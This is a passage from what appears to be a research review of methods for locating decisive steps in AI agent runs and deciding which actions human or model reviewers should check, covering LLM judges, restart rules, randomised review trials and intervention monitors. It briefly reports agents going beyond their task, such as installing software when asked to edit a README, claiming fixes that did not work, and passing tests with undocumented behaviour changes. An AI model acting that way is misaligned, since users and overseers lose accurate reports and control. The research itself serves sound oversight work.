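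This problem is rare in sport, because evenly matched teams each start with a 0.5 probability of winning, so the loser's plays share a net drop of 0.5. The median starting probability in the 47 agent runs was also 0.50, but only because the researchers had picked tasks with mixed results. A typical coding task is more like a match between a professional team and a school team, where no single play matters much to the result.

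The idea that a few decisions matter therefore holds best for tasks an agent solves only some of the time. Even on those tasks, a single drop accounted for half the loss in only about a third of the failures. In the rest, a score could at best point a reviewer to the stretch of the run where the agent adopted a wrong idea and stuck with it. On tasks the agent never solves, the score doesn't help a reviewer choose which steps to read, even if the same correctable mistake ruins every attempt.

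## Can a model find the decisive steps by reading the transcript?

Shen and colleagues needed about 276 continuations to measure how one run's chance of success changed. A judge, meaning a language model that reads the transcript and marks or scores steps, needs to read it only once. When they had GPT-6.1 Sol look for the first mistake in 57 runs, some of them three times, it cost $4.10 in total, or about seven cents a run. A judge can also read runs that nobody can restore, such as those in which the agent sent emails, and it doesn't need hidden tests. It might also help on tasks that the agent never solves, where the chance of success is already zero and can't fall.

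This only helps if the judge marks the right steps. Researchers have checked judges against human readers' labels and, more recently, against measured changes in the agent's chance of success.

### Agreement with human readers

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns working on a question. The judge has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it went wrong.

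They call an action in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to match, would make the run succeed. If there are several, the earliest one counts. This differs from the largest value drop because, in the billing run, it would pick out the wrong edit even for an agent that makes that edit 95 times in 100. Three experts judged what would have happened by reading the logs, without actually replacing any actions. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

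Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as a judge. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the right step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but was still right only 14.2% of the time. Some results were worse than guessing. All but one of the systems produced runs of at most ten steps, where a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time. The judge found it 12.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, even when it had the correct answer to the question.

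Newer models do better on the same runs, but longer runs are still difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on both Who&When and their own LongRCA Bench. In LongRCA Bench, annotators marked the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and was still present at the end of the run. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as in run length, so length may not explain the whole gap in results.

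The paper's own method reached 24.1% on LongRCA Bench, compared with 13.2% for the best of the other five methods. A model first summarises the run in segments and proposes suspicious steps. The method then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions one agent gave another. Finally, the model decides whether the error was already in the instructions or arose when an agent carried them out. On a smaller set of 200 runs, the best result with any model was 31.5%.

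In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the Traverse benchmark from 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Its labels mark the first mistake, which must be a decision rather than a passive read, be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and lead away from a solution. They tested six large models as judges.

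| Runs | Average steps | Exact matches with the human label, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, three methods | 22.2 | 8.7–14.2% |
| Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five methods | 22.2 | 30.4–36.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, six methods | 156.3 | 2.8–24.1% |
| Traverse, software engineering, six models | 27.8 | 7.2–26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use, six models | 34.8 | 22.7–32.3% |
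| Traverse, bioinformatics, six models | 11.7 | 36.8–63.2% |

A reviewer doesn't need the exact step, though. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 picked the labeled step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time.

People also disagree about where a run went wrong. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart, so a score of 24.1% is better than it looks. The Traverse annotators agreed much more often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their runs were much shorter, which probably helped.

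### Telling good runs from bad ones

Rahman and colleagues also asked the judges whether each run contained a mistake. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with mistakes, but 39% of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the runs with mistakes. The usual summary of such results is the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of runs with mistakes that were caught. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 score, 69.9%, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored 67.5%, because 306 of the 600 software runs contained a mistake.

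They then trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, to do better. Gemini 3 Flash received the human labels and wrote an explanation of why each step was right or wrong. Scout was first trained to imitate these explanations, then to produce its own verdicts, with a reward when they matched the labels. Most steps are correct, so a simple reward would favour a model that approved everything. The reward was therefore the share of correct steps that Scout approved multiplied by the share of mistakes it caught, so approving every step scores zero on any run that contains a mistake.

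According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in bioinformatics, which it wasn't trained on. They also used it to choose the best of several runs at the same task, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A company could use such a model to decide which runs to distrust. But these gains depend on Scout's verdict on the whole run, so they don't show that the steps it marks are the ones a person should read.

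### Labels and measured drops

A judge could match human labels perfectly and still miss the step where the agent lost its chance of success. Shen and colleagues could check this because they had already measured how that chance changed in 47 failed runs. They gave the runs to four OpenAI models, with the instructions from Traverse. Of the 188 answers, 26 reported no mistake and 162 each marked a step. They then ran at least 16 continuations from just before each marked step and 16 from just after.

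For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, or a stretch of a few steps that contained it. Another 43 marked a step after the point of no return.

A person with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones, without knowing which had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same 40 runs from the same pages.

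| Reader | No mistake found | Before the decisive step | On it | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (30 failed runs) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 of 10 |
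| Human (30 failed runs) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human was much better than the newest judges at not flagging successful runs, but hardly better at finding the decisive step. The researchers measured how the probability of success changed at ten of the steps the human labeled, and at five of them it didn't fall.

These results understate the judges' accuracy. In simulations, the measurement procedure usually missed the exact decisive step, so a judge that always named the true step would still often disagree with the measured one. Sixteen continuations on each side are also too few to detect a small drop reliably. If a step lowered the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the measurement would show no drop about a third of the time.

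A fairer test measures the share of a run's total loss that lies close to the marked step. Shen and colleagues calculated this share for each reader, counting "no mistake" answers as zero.

| Step chosen by | Share of the loss within one step | Share of the loss within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 10% |
| The agent's first edit | 7% | 15% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 13% |
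| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8% | 19% |
| Human | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 26% |

The GPT-6 judges are clearly better than chance. But a reviewer who read the seven steps around GPT-6 Astra's label would see only about a quarter of the loss on average.

A judge that flags a successful run may be right, because an agent can make a real mistake and then fix it. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task 72% of the time after their first mistake. Still, a judge that flags eight out of ten successful runs doesn't help a reviewer decide which runs need attention. The two GPT-6 judges flagged all ten of the smaller agent's successful runs.

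The evidence is also narrow. Both agents ran on Qwen models, and all the tasks came from one set of bug reports. The four main judges came from a single company, there was only one human reader, and the judges saw only ten successful runs per agent. The results for the smaller agent were similar, with the judges identifying the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers.

### What a label can still be good for

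The runs that Shen and colleagues read closely may explain why the labels and the drops differ. In the Requests run, the measured drop came at step 25, when the agent wrote a script to test its diagnosis. Both GPT-6 judges marked step 24, where the agent adopted that diagnosis. This counts as a miss in the table above, but a reviewer who read step 24 would have found the mistake. In the SymPy run, both judges marked step 7, where the agent formed its wrong theory.

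Other labels came after the decisive step. In the Matplotlib run, the agent lost its chance at step 6, during a file search. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and OpenAI o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed. Overall, 31% of the labels were on edits, compared with 6% of the decisive steps.

Judges therefore tend to mark the step where a wrong idea becomes visible, either in the agent's reasoning or in its code. That step may be better for someone who wants to understand a failure or tell the agent what to repair, because they would have learned very little from the file search at step 6. It is less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run, since the chance of success may already be gone by then.

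The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that the marked step was right, because a habitual error causes almost no drop. Testing whether the marked steps were decisive in the Who&When sense would require replacing them with correct actions and rerunning the agent, which Shen and colleagues didn't do. Their result shows only that the labels are a poor guide to where this agent lost its chance of success.

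Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs had no clear turning point. Asking a model to name one decisive step is a poor fit for those runs.

The label can also change when a judge rereads the same run or a different judge reads it. When Shen and colleagues gave 20 runs to each judge three times, GPT-6 Astra repeated its answer on 19 of them, but OpenAI o3 on only 5. The highest agreement between judges of different generations was between GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, which gave the same answer on 21 of 57 runs.

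Counting labels over many runs is safer than relying on a single label. In the multi-agent system that Zhang, Yin and colleagues examined most closely, all three ways of reading the transcripts correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. An engineer deciding which part of a system to improve could use that result even though most of the step labels were wrong.

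### Restarting where a judge points

One use for a label would be deciding when to abandon a failing run and restart the task with the steps that remain. Shen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing when to restart. Their measured restart point is the first step at which the probability of success would be at least 0.10 higher from restarting than from continuing. They calculated the results from runs they already had.

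| When the agent restarts | Expected success, all runs | Expected success, failed runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 | 0 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.41 | 0.12 |
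| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at any judge's label lowered it. On failed runs alone (last column), the GPT-6 judges' labels did slightly better than the measured point. They lowered success overall because the judges also flagged most successful runs, and restarting a run that was about to succeed discards that success.

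The calculation assumes that the rules based on measurements never restart a successful run. The researchers couldn't test this because they had measured the chance of success only in failed runs. The assumption gives those rules an advantage the judges didn't have. On failed runs alone, even restarting at step 10 every time beat all the other rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing which runs will fail than for the value of finding the right step.

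The agent also made real restarts for the 30 of the 47 failed runs that had a measured restart point. Each run got eight fresh attempts, limited to the number of steps that would have remained. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% if the original runs had carried on.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there is the same as carrying on, so any apparent advantage in those runs can only be noise. Their fresh attempts succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 27% for carrying on. For the other 17 runs, the figures were 49% and 25%, so restarting partway through seems to have helped. The researchers did not actually restart any runs at the steps the judges labeled.

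Nobody would use the measured restart point directly, because finding it takes hundreds of continuations, and any that passed the tests would already have solved the task. It mainly shows how much could be gained from an accurate estimate that takes little compute. The judges' labels didn't save much compute in the measurement. Starting the search at GPT-6.1 Sol's label reduced the average from 276 continuations to 255, and the label led directly to a large drop in only 40 of 940 simulated searches.

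### Asking whether each action helped

The judges in these studies had to pick out one mistake. A reviewer could instead ask, for example, whether the agent made choices the user never approved, or ask for a score for every action. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two questions for scoring each action: whether the task would succeed after it, and whether it helped achieve the goal.

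The tests used six models that answered with a choice or a number instead of free text. Most of the tests took place in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs, such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet. The table gives the average scores from one of the models, JEV, when it could see the whole run.

| Type of action | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did this action help?" |
|---|---|---|
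| Completes part of the goal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changes nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Within a single run, the average gap in scores between the most useful actions and the useless ones was 0.36 for the question about helping and 0.05 for the question about success. The question about helping gave the larger gap for all six models. A judge that can see how a run ended will give nearly the same prediction of success at every step.

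JEV's scores also improved when it was given the whole run. In one run, the agent put the mug in the cabinet before heating it, then had to take it out again. Given only the steps up to the one being scored, JEV gave this premature move 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole run, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76.

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores as extra feedback to train a small model on the same game. Rewarding only the final result, the usual method, gave a success rate of 72.8%. When JEV scored actions using the whole run, adding scores from the question about helping raised the rate to 82.9%, while adding scores from the question about success lowered it to 69.3%. When JEV used only the steps so far, the two questions worked about equally well, at 78.3% and 79.0%. The choice of question therefore seems to matter much more for review after a run than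 during one. Scoring every action in 19,200 training runs with JEV cost about $30.

This is a promising way to use a judge when reviewing a finished run, but the test was easier than Shen and colleagues' test. The household tasks took at most 30 actions and had clear intermediate goals, and the useless actions were ones that changed nothing. In a coding run, the step that matters may be a sensible-looking file search that commits the agent to the wrong diagnosis, and a judge could easily decide it helped.

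## At which steps does a review improve the result?

Reviewing a very important decision can still be a poor use of a reviewer's time, because the agent almost always gets it right or because the reviewer couldn't tell if it were wrong.

### The gain from one review

Suppose a reviewer checks a proposed action before it runs, and the action is either right or wrong. The review helps if the reviewer corrects a wrong action, and does harm if the reviewer replaces a right action with a wrong one. It also takes time, which we can express in the same units as success probability.

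gain from review = q × c × L − (1 − q) × h × L − k

- q is the chance that the action is wrong
- c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong action
- L is the loss if a wrong action stands, meaning how much lower the success probability is than after the right action
- h is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right action
- k is the cost of the reviewer's time

The formula assumes that a wrong correction does as much damage as the agent's own error would. Without its last term, the formula gives the review effect.

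In a fictional example, an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new booking system. At step A it chooses which database to write to. It rarely picks the wrong one, and most reviewers would notice if it did. At step B it converts the appointment times to another format. It often gets the conversion wrong, and a reviewer can check it. At step C it decides why some appointments are missing, and the answer depends on code the reviewer has never seen. The last column doesn't account for wrong corrections or the time a review takes.

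| Step | Loss, L | Error chance, q | Correction chance, c | Expected swing, 2q(1 − q)L | Gain, q × c × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.010 |

Ranking the steps by loss gives A, C, B. Ranking them by expected swing, which is the leverage of an action with two possible results, gives C, B, A. Ranking them by gain gives B, C, A, so a reviewer with time for one step should read B, even though it has the smallest loss. If the agent got all three steps wrong, B would also have the smallest measured value drop, at 0.11, compared with 0.49 at A and 0.30 at C.

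The gain can also be large for habitual errors, which value drops and leverage mostly miss. In the billing run, an agent that rounded every line 95% of the time had a value drop of only 0.04 at that wrong edit. But its success probability would have been 0.80 higher after the right edit, so a reviewer who corrects half of these errors would produce a gain of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.38.

Wrong corrections can reverse these results. If the clinic's reviewer wrongly changes one in 20 correct actions, the gain falls to about −0.017 at A, 0.022 at B and −0.005 at C, so only B is still worth reviewing. The harm is greatest at steps where a lot is at stake and the agent is usually right, which are the steps a cautious manager might most want to check.

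Continuations can provide estimates of the chance of an error and, if someone knows the right action, the loss. The other two chances depend on the reviewer, so someone has to carry out reviews to measure them.

### When corrections do harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did similar accounting for whole runs. They trained a small model to predict failure. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation.

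change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The interventions help only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where p is the share of runs that fail without help, r is the share of those failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that they cause to fail.

The predictor was accurate, rating a failing case above a succeeding one about 94% of the time. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points. A third agent succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 54% with the predictor at its best setting, and 48% with interventions at a random 20% of steps.

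The interventions did help on ALFWorld, a text game of household jobs, where one agent failed 89% of the time in a pilot of 50 tasks. They turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, so they would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest significant improvement in the success rate was from 5.8% to 8.6%.

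These agents learned only that they were probably failing, and a good reviewer would tell them much more. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested more specific corrections in *ReplayRCA*. They gave 13 models the records of failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and let each model replace one action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its original action.

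A reviewer can intervene one step away from the right place and make the result worse. In one of these runs, the agent had worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but failed to send the required email correctly. Nine models each rewrote the email, and at least four of five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one of five in the control. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent's refund was left unchanged.

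Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened. The model checked each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent took it, and could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. On the 62 runs heading for failure, the replacements raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. Each model also stepped in on one to eight of the 25 runs heading for success, which barely changed the results. Specific corrections therefore seem much safer than bare warnings, at least in this setting. The gains would be smaller on ordinary work, because the failures came from runs that the agent almost never rescued by itself.

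Models that were good at explaining failures were not always as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, but by only 31 when it watched live. In the live test, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference.

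### Letting a coin choose what to review

Canale and Soulis could restore every run exactly, which is rarely possible in ordinary work. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measured the effects of review without restoring runs. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software holds it and flips a coin to decide whether a reviewer checks the call or it runs unchecked. The design comes from health research, where it is called a micro-randomised trial.

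Choosing calls by coin flip matters because people would otherwise review the ones that looked suspicious. Runs with reviewed calls would then fail more often, even if every review helped. With a coin flip, the reviewed and unreviewed calls are alike on average, so any lasting difference in the final results comes from the reviews. Each run also provides a comparison at every call it contains.

To make the estimates more precise, a model trained on other runs predicts the final result from what had happened before the call. Let m₁ be its prediction with a review, m₀ its prediction without one, and Y the actual result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a fair coin, each call gets a score:

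if reviewed: (m₁ − m₀) + 2 × (Y − m₁)

if not reviewed: (m₁ − m₀) − 2 × (Y − m₀)

For example, if the predictions are 0.6 and 0.5, a reviewed call scores 0.9 when the run succeeds and −1.1 when it fails. A single score means little, but the average over many calls of the same kind estimates the review effect. Poor predictions make the interval wider but don't bias the average, because their errors cancel between the reviewed and unreviewed calls.

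### Why single effects don't add up

The effect of a review depends on what reviewers do later in the run, so Sawarni and colleagues define three effects. To see how they differ, suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. The agent looks up an order and then cancels it, but 40% of the time it picks the wrong one. A review of either step catches the mistake half the time, and the run fails if nobody catches it.

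| Effect | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Review now, later reviews random | Reviewing the lookup or not, with a coin flip for the cancellation | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |
| Review now, no later reviews | Reviewing the lookup or not, with no review of the cancellation | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Policy gain | Reviewing both calls or never reviewing | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |

The numbers in each subtraction are failure rates. Reviewing only the lookup lowers the failure rate by 0.20, and so does reviewing only the cancellation. Reviewing both lowers it by 0.30 instead of 0.40, because the two reviews sometimes catch the same mistake.

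The combined gain from several reviews can also be larger than the sum of their separate gains. In Sharma's payment simulation, for example, the loss from paired faults was prevented only when both were corrected. Reviews also change what the agent does next, so a policy of reviewing certain calls leads to situations that would not have come up without it. Estimating the value of a reviewing policy therefore requires estimating the gain from the whole policy.

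Estimating a review's effect is harder when later reviews are assumed to follow the policy than when they are random, because few recorded runs follow the policy. For example, if a coin flip decides whether each call is reviewed, the chance that the next ten calls all go unreviewed is one in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that a review's effect depends in a simple way on a list of features, such as which tool the agent proposes and whether an earlier call returned an error. They use this model to subtract the effects of reviews that happened but that the policy would not have made, and to add the effects of reviews that it would have made but that did not happen. The estimates can be wrong if the model is wrong.

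### Which reviews helped

The first test used τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The researchers tested two agents, one running on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, was the reviewer. It had access to the conversation and the shop's rules but could not search the customer database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

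For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviews had positive estimated effects both on calls that look something up and on calls that change something. The 95% intervals were above zero for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but included zero for changing the payment method and searching the catalogue. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, the average effect on lookups was close to zero, but reviewing lookups of customers' account details helped, with an interval above zero.

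Sawarni and colleagues then evaluated nine policies for the GPT-5 nano agent, each of which reviews every call of one type and no other calls. They estimated the gains from the 2,280 randomised runs and also tested the policies directly, with 456 new runs each. For all nine policies, both estimates were positive and their intervals overlapped. For eight, the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the randomised runs. This is reassuring about the model, although wide intervals overlap easily. The direct tests took 4,104 runs in total, while the randomised runs can also be used to evaluate other policies.

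In ToolSandbox, an agent does jobs on a simulated phone and earns partial credit for incomplete work. Across all the tools for time and calculations, a review raised the GPT-5 nano agent's score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp, the estimated effect was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). Timestamp calls may resemble step B in the clinic example, where errors are fairly common and easy to check, but the study did not measure error frequency and ease of checking separately.

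The timestamp result could also be partly luck. The researchers looked at 49 overlapping groups of calls, so even if no review had any effect, we would expect two or three of the 95% intervals to exclude zero. The largest estimates also tend to be too high (the winner's curse). Sawarni and colleagues treat such results as candidates for a separate trial, which seems right.

A third experiment, on the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench, used a coin flip to decide whether the agent received misleading feedback. The effect of this feedback on rule violations varied with the state of the run.

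The main limit in applying these results to human review is that the reviewer was a model, GPT-6 Luna. A person may know things that the model doesn't, but may also skim or lose patience by the fiftieth call. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works than of which steps people should read. The agents were also small, and a stronger agent would make fewer errors for a reviewer to correct.

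The method gives imprecise estimates for rare actions, which may include the most damaging ones. For example, the agent seldom used a tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, and the intervals for that tool ranged from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

Estimating the effect of a review takes a lot of data, even for common actions. When about half of runs succeed, estimating an effect as small as the one at step B to a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 calls from separate runs, half of them reviewed. With a biased coin that sends only one call in 20 to a reviewer, the same precision takes about 53,000 calls but only about 2,600 reviews. That would suit a company with plenty of agent runs and few reviewers.

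### Learning when to step in

A policy could also learn from measured effects when to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs of two agents on household jobs, online shopping and tasks in simulated apps. At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help and let the agent continue to the end after each, for about 82,000 continuations in total. The four kinds were a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's correction, a stronger model's choice of next action, and advice based on common past failures.

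On successful runs of the app tasks, helping at a random step lowered the score with all four methods, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. On failed runs, the best step for helping depended on the method. The methods overlapped moderately in which runs they could save, but their rankings of the steps had average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. If human reviewers differ as much, a single list of important steps will not suit all of them.

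Help was often most useful at a step other than the one that looked wrong. In the runs that could be saved, help was most useful in the middle, while the first error a judge identified usually came in the last third. On average, help at a step judged incorrect improved the result less than help at a step judged correct.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the effect of helping at each step. It used the step's position in the run and 14 measures of how unsure the agent's model was, calculated mainly from the probabilities the model gave its own words. To limit harm, they set the monitor's threshold so that it intervened in at most a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. They also trained versions of the monitor on other targets. The table shows one agent's success rate on the app tasks.

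| What the monitor learned to predict | Stepping in after seeing the whole run | Stepping in during the run |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether the step is correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Success probability if the agent carries on alone | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Measured effect of helping | 73.4% | 73.6% |

Success probability, which value drops are based on, was a useful target, but the effect of helping was a better one. The gap is only about two percentage points, about as large as the variation between random splits of the tasks, so this is modest evidence.

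Across all the tasks, both agents and both kinds of timing, the monitor trained on measured effects raised scores by 7.8 points on average. Some of this gain came from giving the agent another try. On the household tasks, when the monitor saw the whole run, the two agents gained 10.7 and 25.9 points. These gains fell to 5.0 and 17.3 points after subtracting what the agents gained from resuming at the same step with no message. The monitor needs new measurements for every agent, type of task and kind of help.

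In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show more directly why predicting failure isn't enough. They restored runs on household jobs and compared carrying on, handing over to an expert and giving up. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%, because many could no longer be saved. The risk score did not distinguish the two groups. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

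Zhang and colleagues then tested two controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. The controller trained to predict failure handed over 48% of runs to the expert and succeeded on 37%. The controller trained on the results of handing over handed over only 35% of runs and succeeded on 45%. This is a clear improvement, but the expert took over the rest of the job, which is a much larger intervention than reviewing one step. The advantage was small in tests on school mathematics and multi-step questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer.

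A policy trained on single interventions can go wrong when it intervenes repeatedly. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose between asking the user, searching and acting. The training data came from 3,115 single choices, each followed by the agent carrying on alone, but in use the controller could override the agent at every turn. The researchers compared five rules for limiting these overrides. Only one still helped after they adjusted for the mix of tasks: the controller hands back control for the rest of the run once it has proposed the same type of action three times in a row.

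*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used judgments instead of measured effects. GPT-5.5 read recorded coding runs and marked whether to allow each action, redirect the agent or pause for a person. Human checkers rejected about a quarter of the proposed interventions. A small model trained on the remaining labels receives only the run so far and the proposed action. It improved task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 bug reports, and by up to 10% on 100 tasks with essential details missing, where the agent sometimes had to ask a person. Such labels are much easier to collect than continuations, but each is a judgment about whether intervening would have helped.

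## Which important decisions does a success score miss?

Baseball teams agree before a game that whoever scores more runs wins, so win probability covers everything the game is meant to decide. An agent and its user rarely agree so fully on what counts as success. The tests for a bug fix check only part of what the user wants, so the billing agent could have emailed every customer without lowering its chance of passing the tests.

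METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' bug fixes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of their objections concerned code that didn't work properly, not its style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

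### Changes that pass the tests

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find decisions that a user would want to check. They call a model that does this a monitor. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts.

SilentSwap made five small changes to the code of each of 100 documented software projects. Each change makes the program behave differently from its documentation. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might start accepting answers with a similar meaning. The project's existing tests still had to pass, both with each change alone and with all five together. If those tests define success, an agent that made such a change would show no value drop, however many continuations anyone ran.

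SpecGAP deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of 100 projects and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour that the code contains but the documentation no longer specifies. One deleted requirement specified how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse the ranking of the models being compared. An agent working from the incomplete documentation would have to choose a rule itself, and the user might never learn that it had made a choice.

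FeedbackTrace uses 100 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat* in which the user objected to something the agent had done. Users in *SWE-chat* reverted finished work or reported that a feature was still broken after the agent said it had fixed it. One interrupted an agent that had been asked to update a README file but had begun installing software. The monitor receives the session up to just before the objection and has to name the decision the user should have checked, citing one or two pieces of evidence.

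The table gives eight monitors' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In each pair, the first number is the score on the original material, and the second is the score on the same material after a program organised it into a graph.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: unspecified choices found (F1) | SilentSwap: changed lines located | FeedbackTrace: match with the decision the user objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.49 |
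| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

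All the monitors ran with reasoning off or at a low setting, so these scores may understate what they can do. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because the monitor's instructions for FeedbackTrace stated that every session contained such a decision.

Sun and colleagues also tested three of the monitors without that hint, on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its flags barely help a reviewer choose which sessions to read. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%.

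### Organising the evidence

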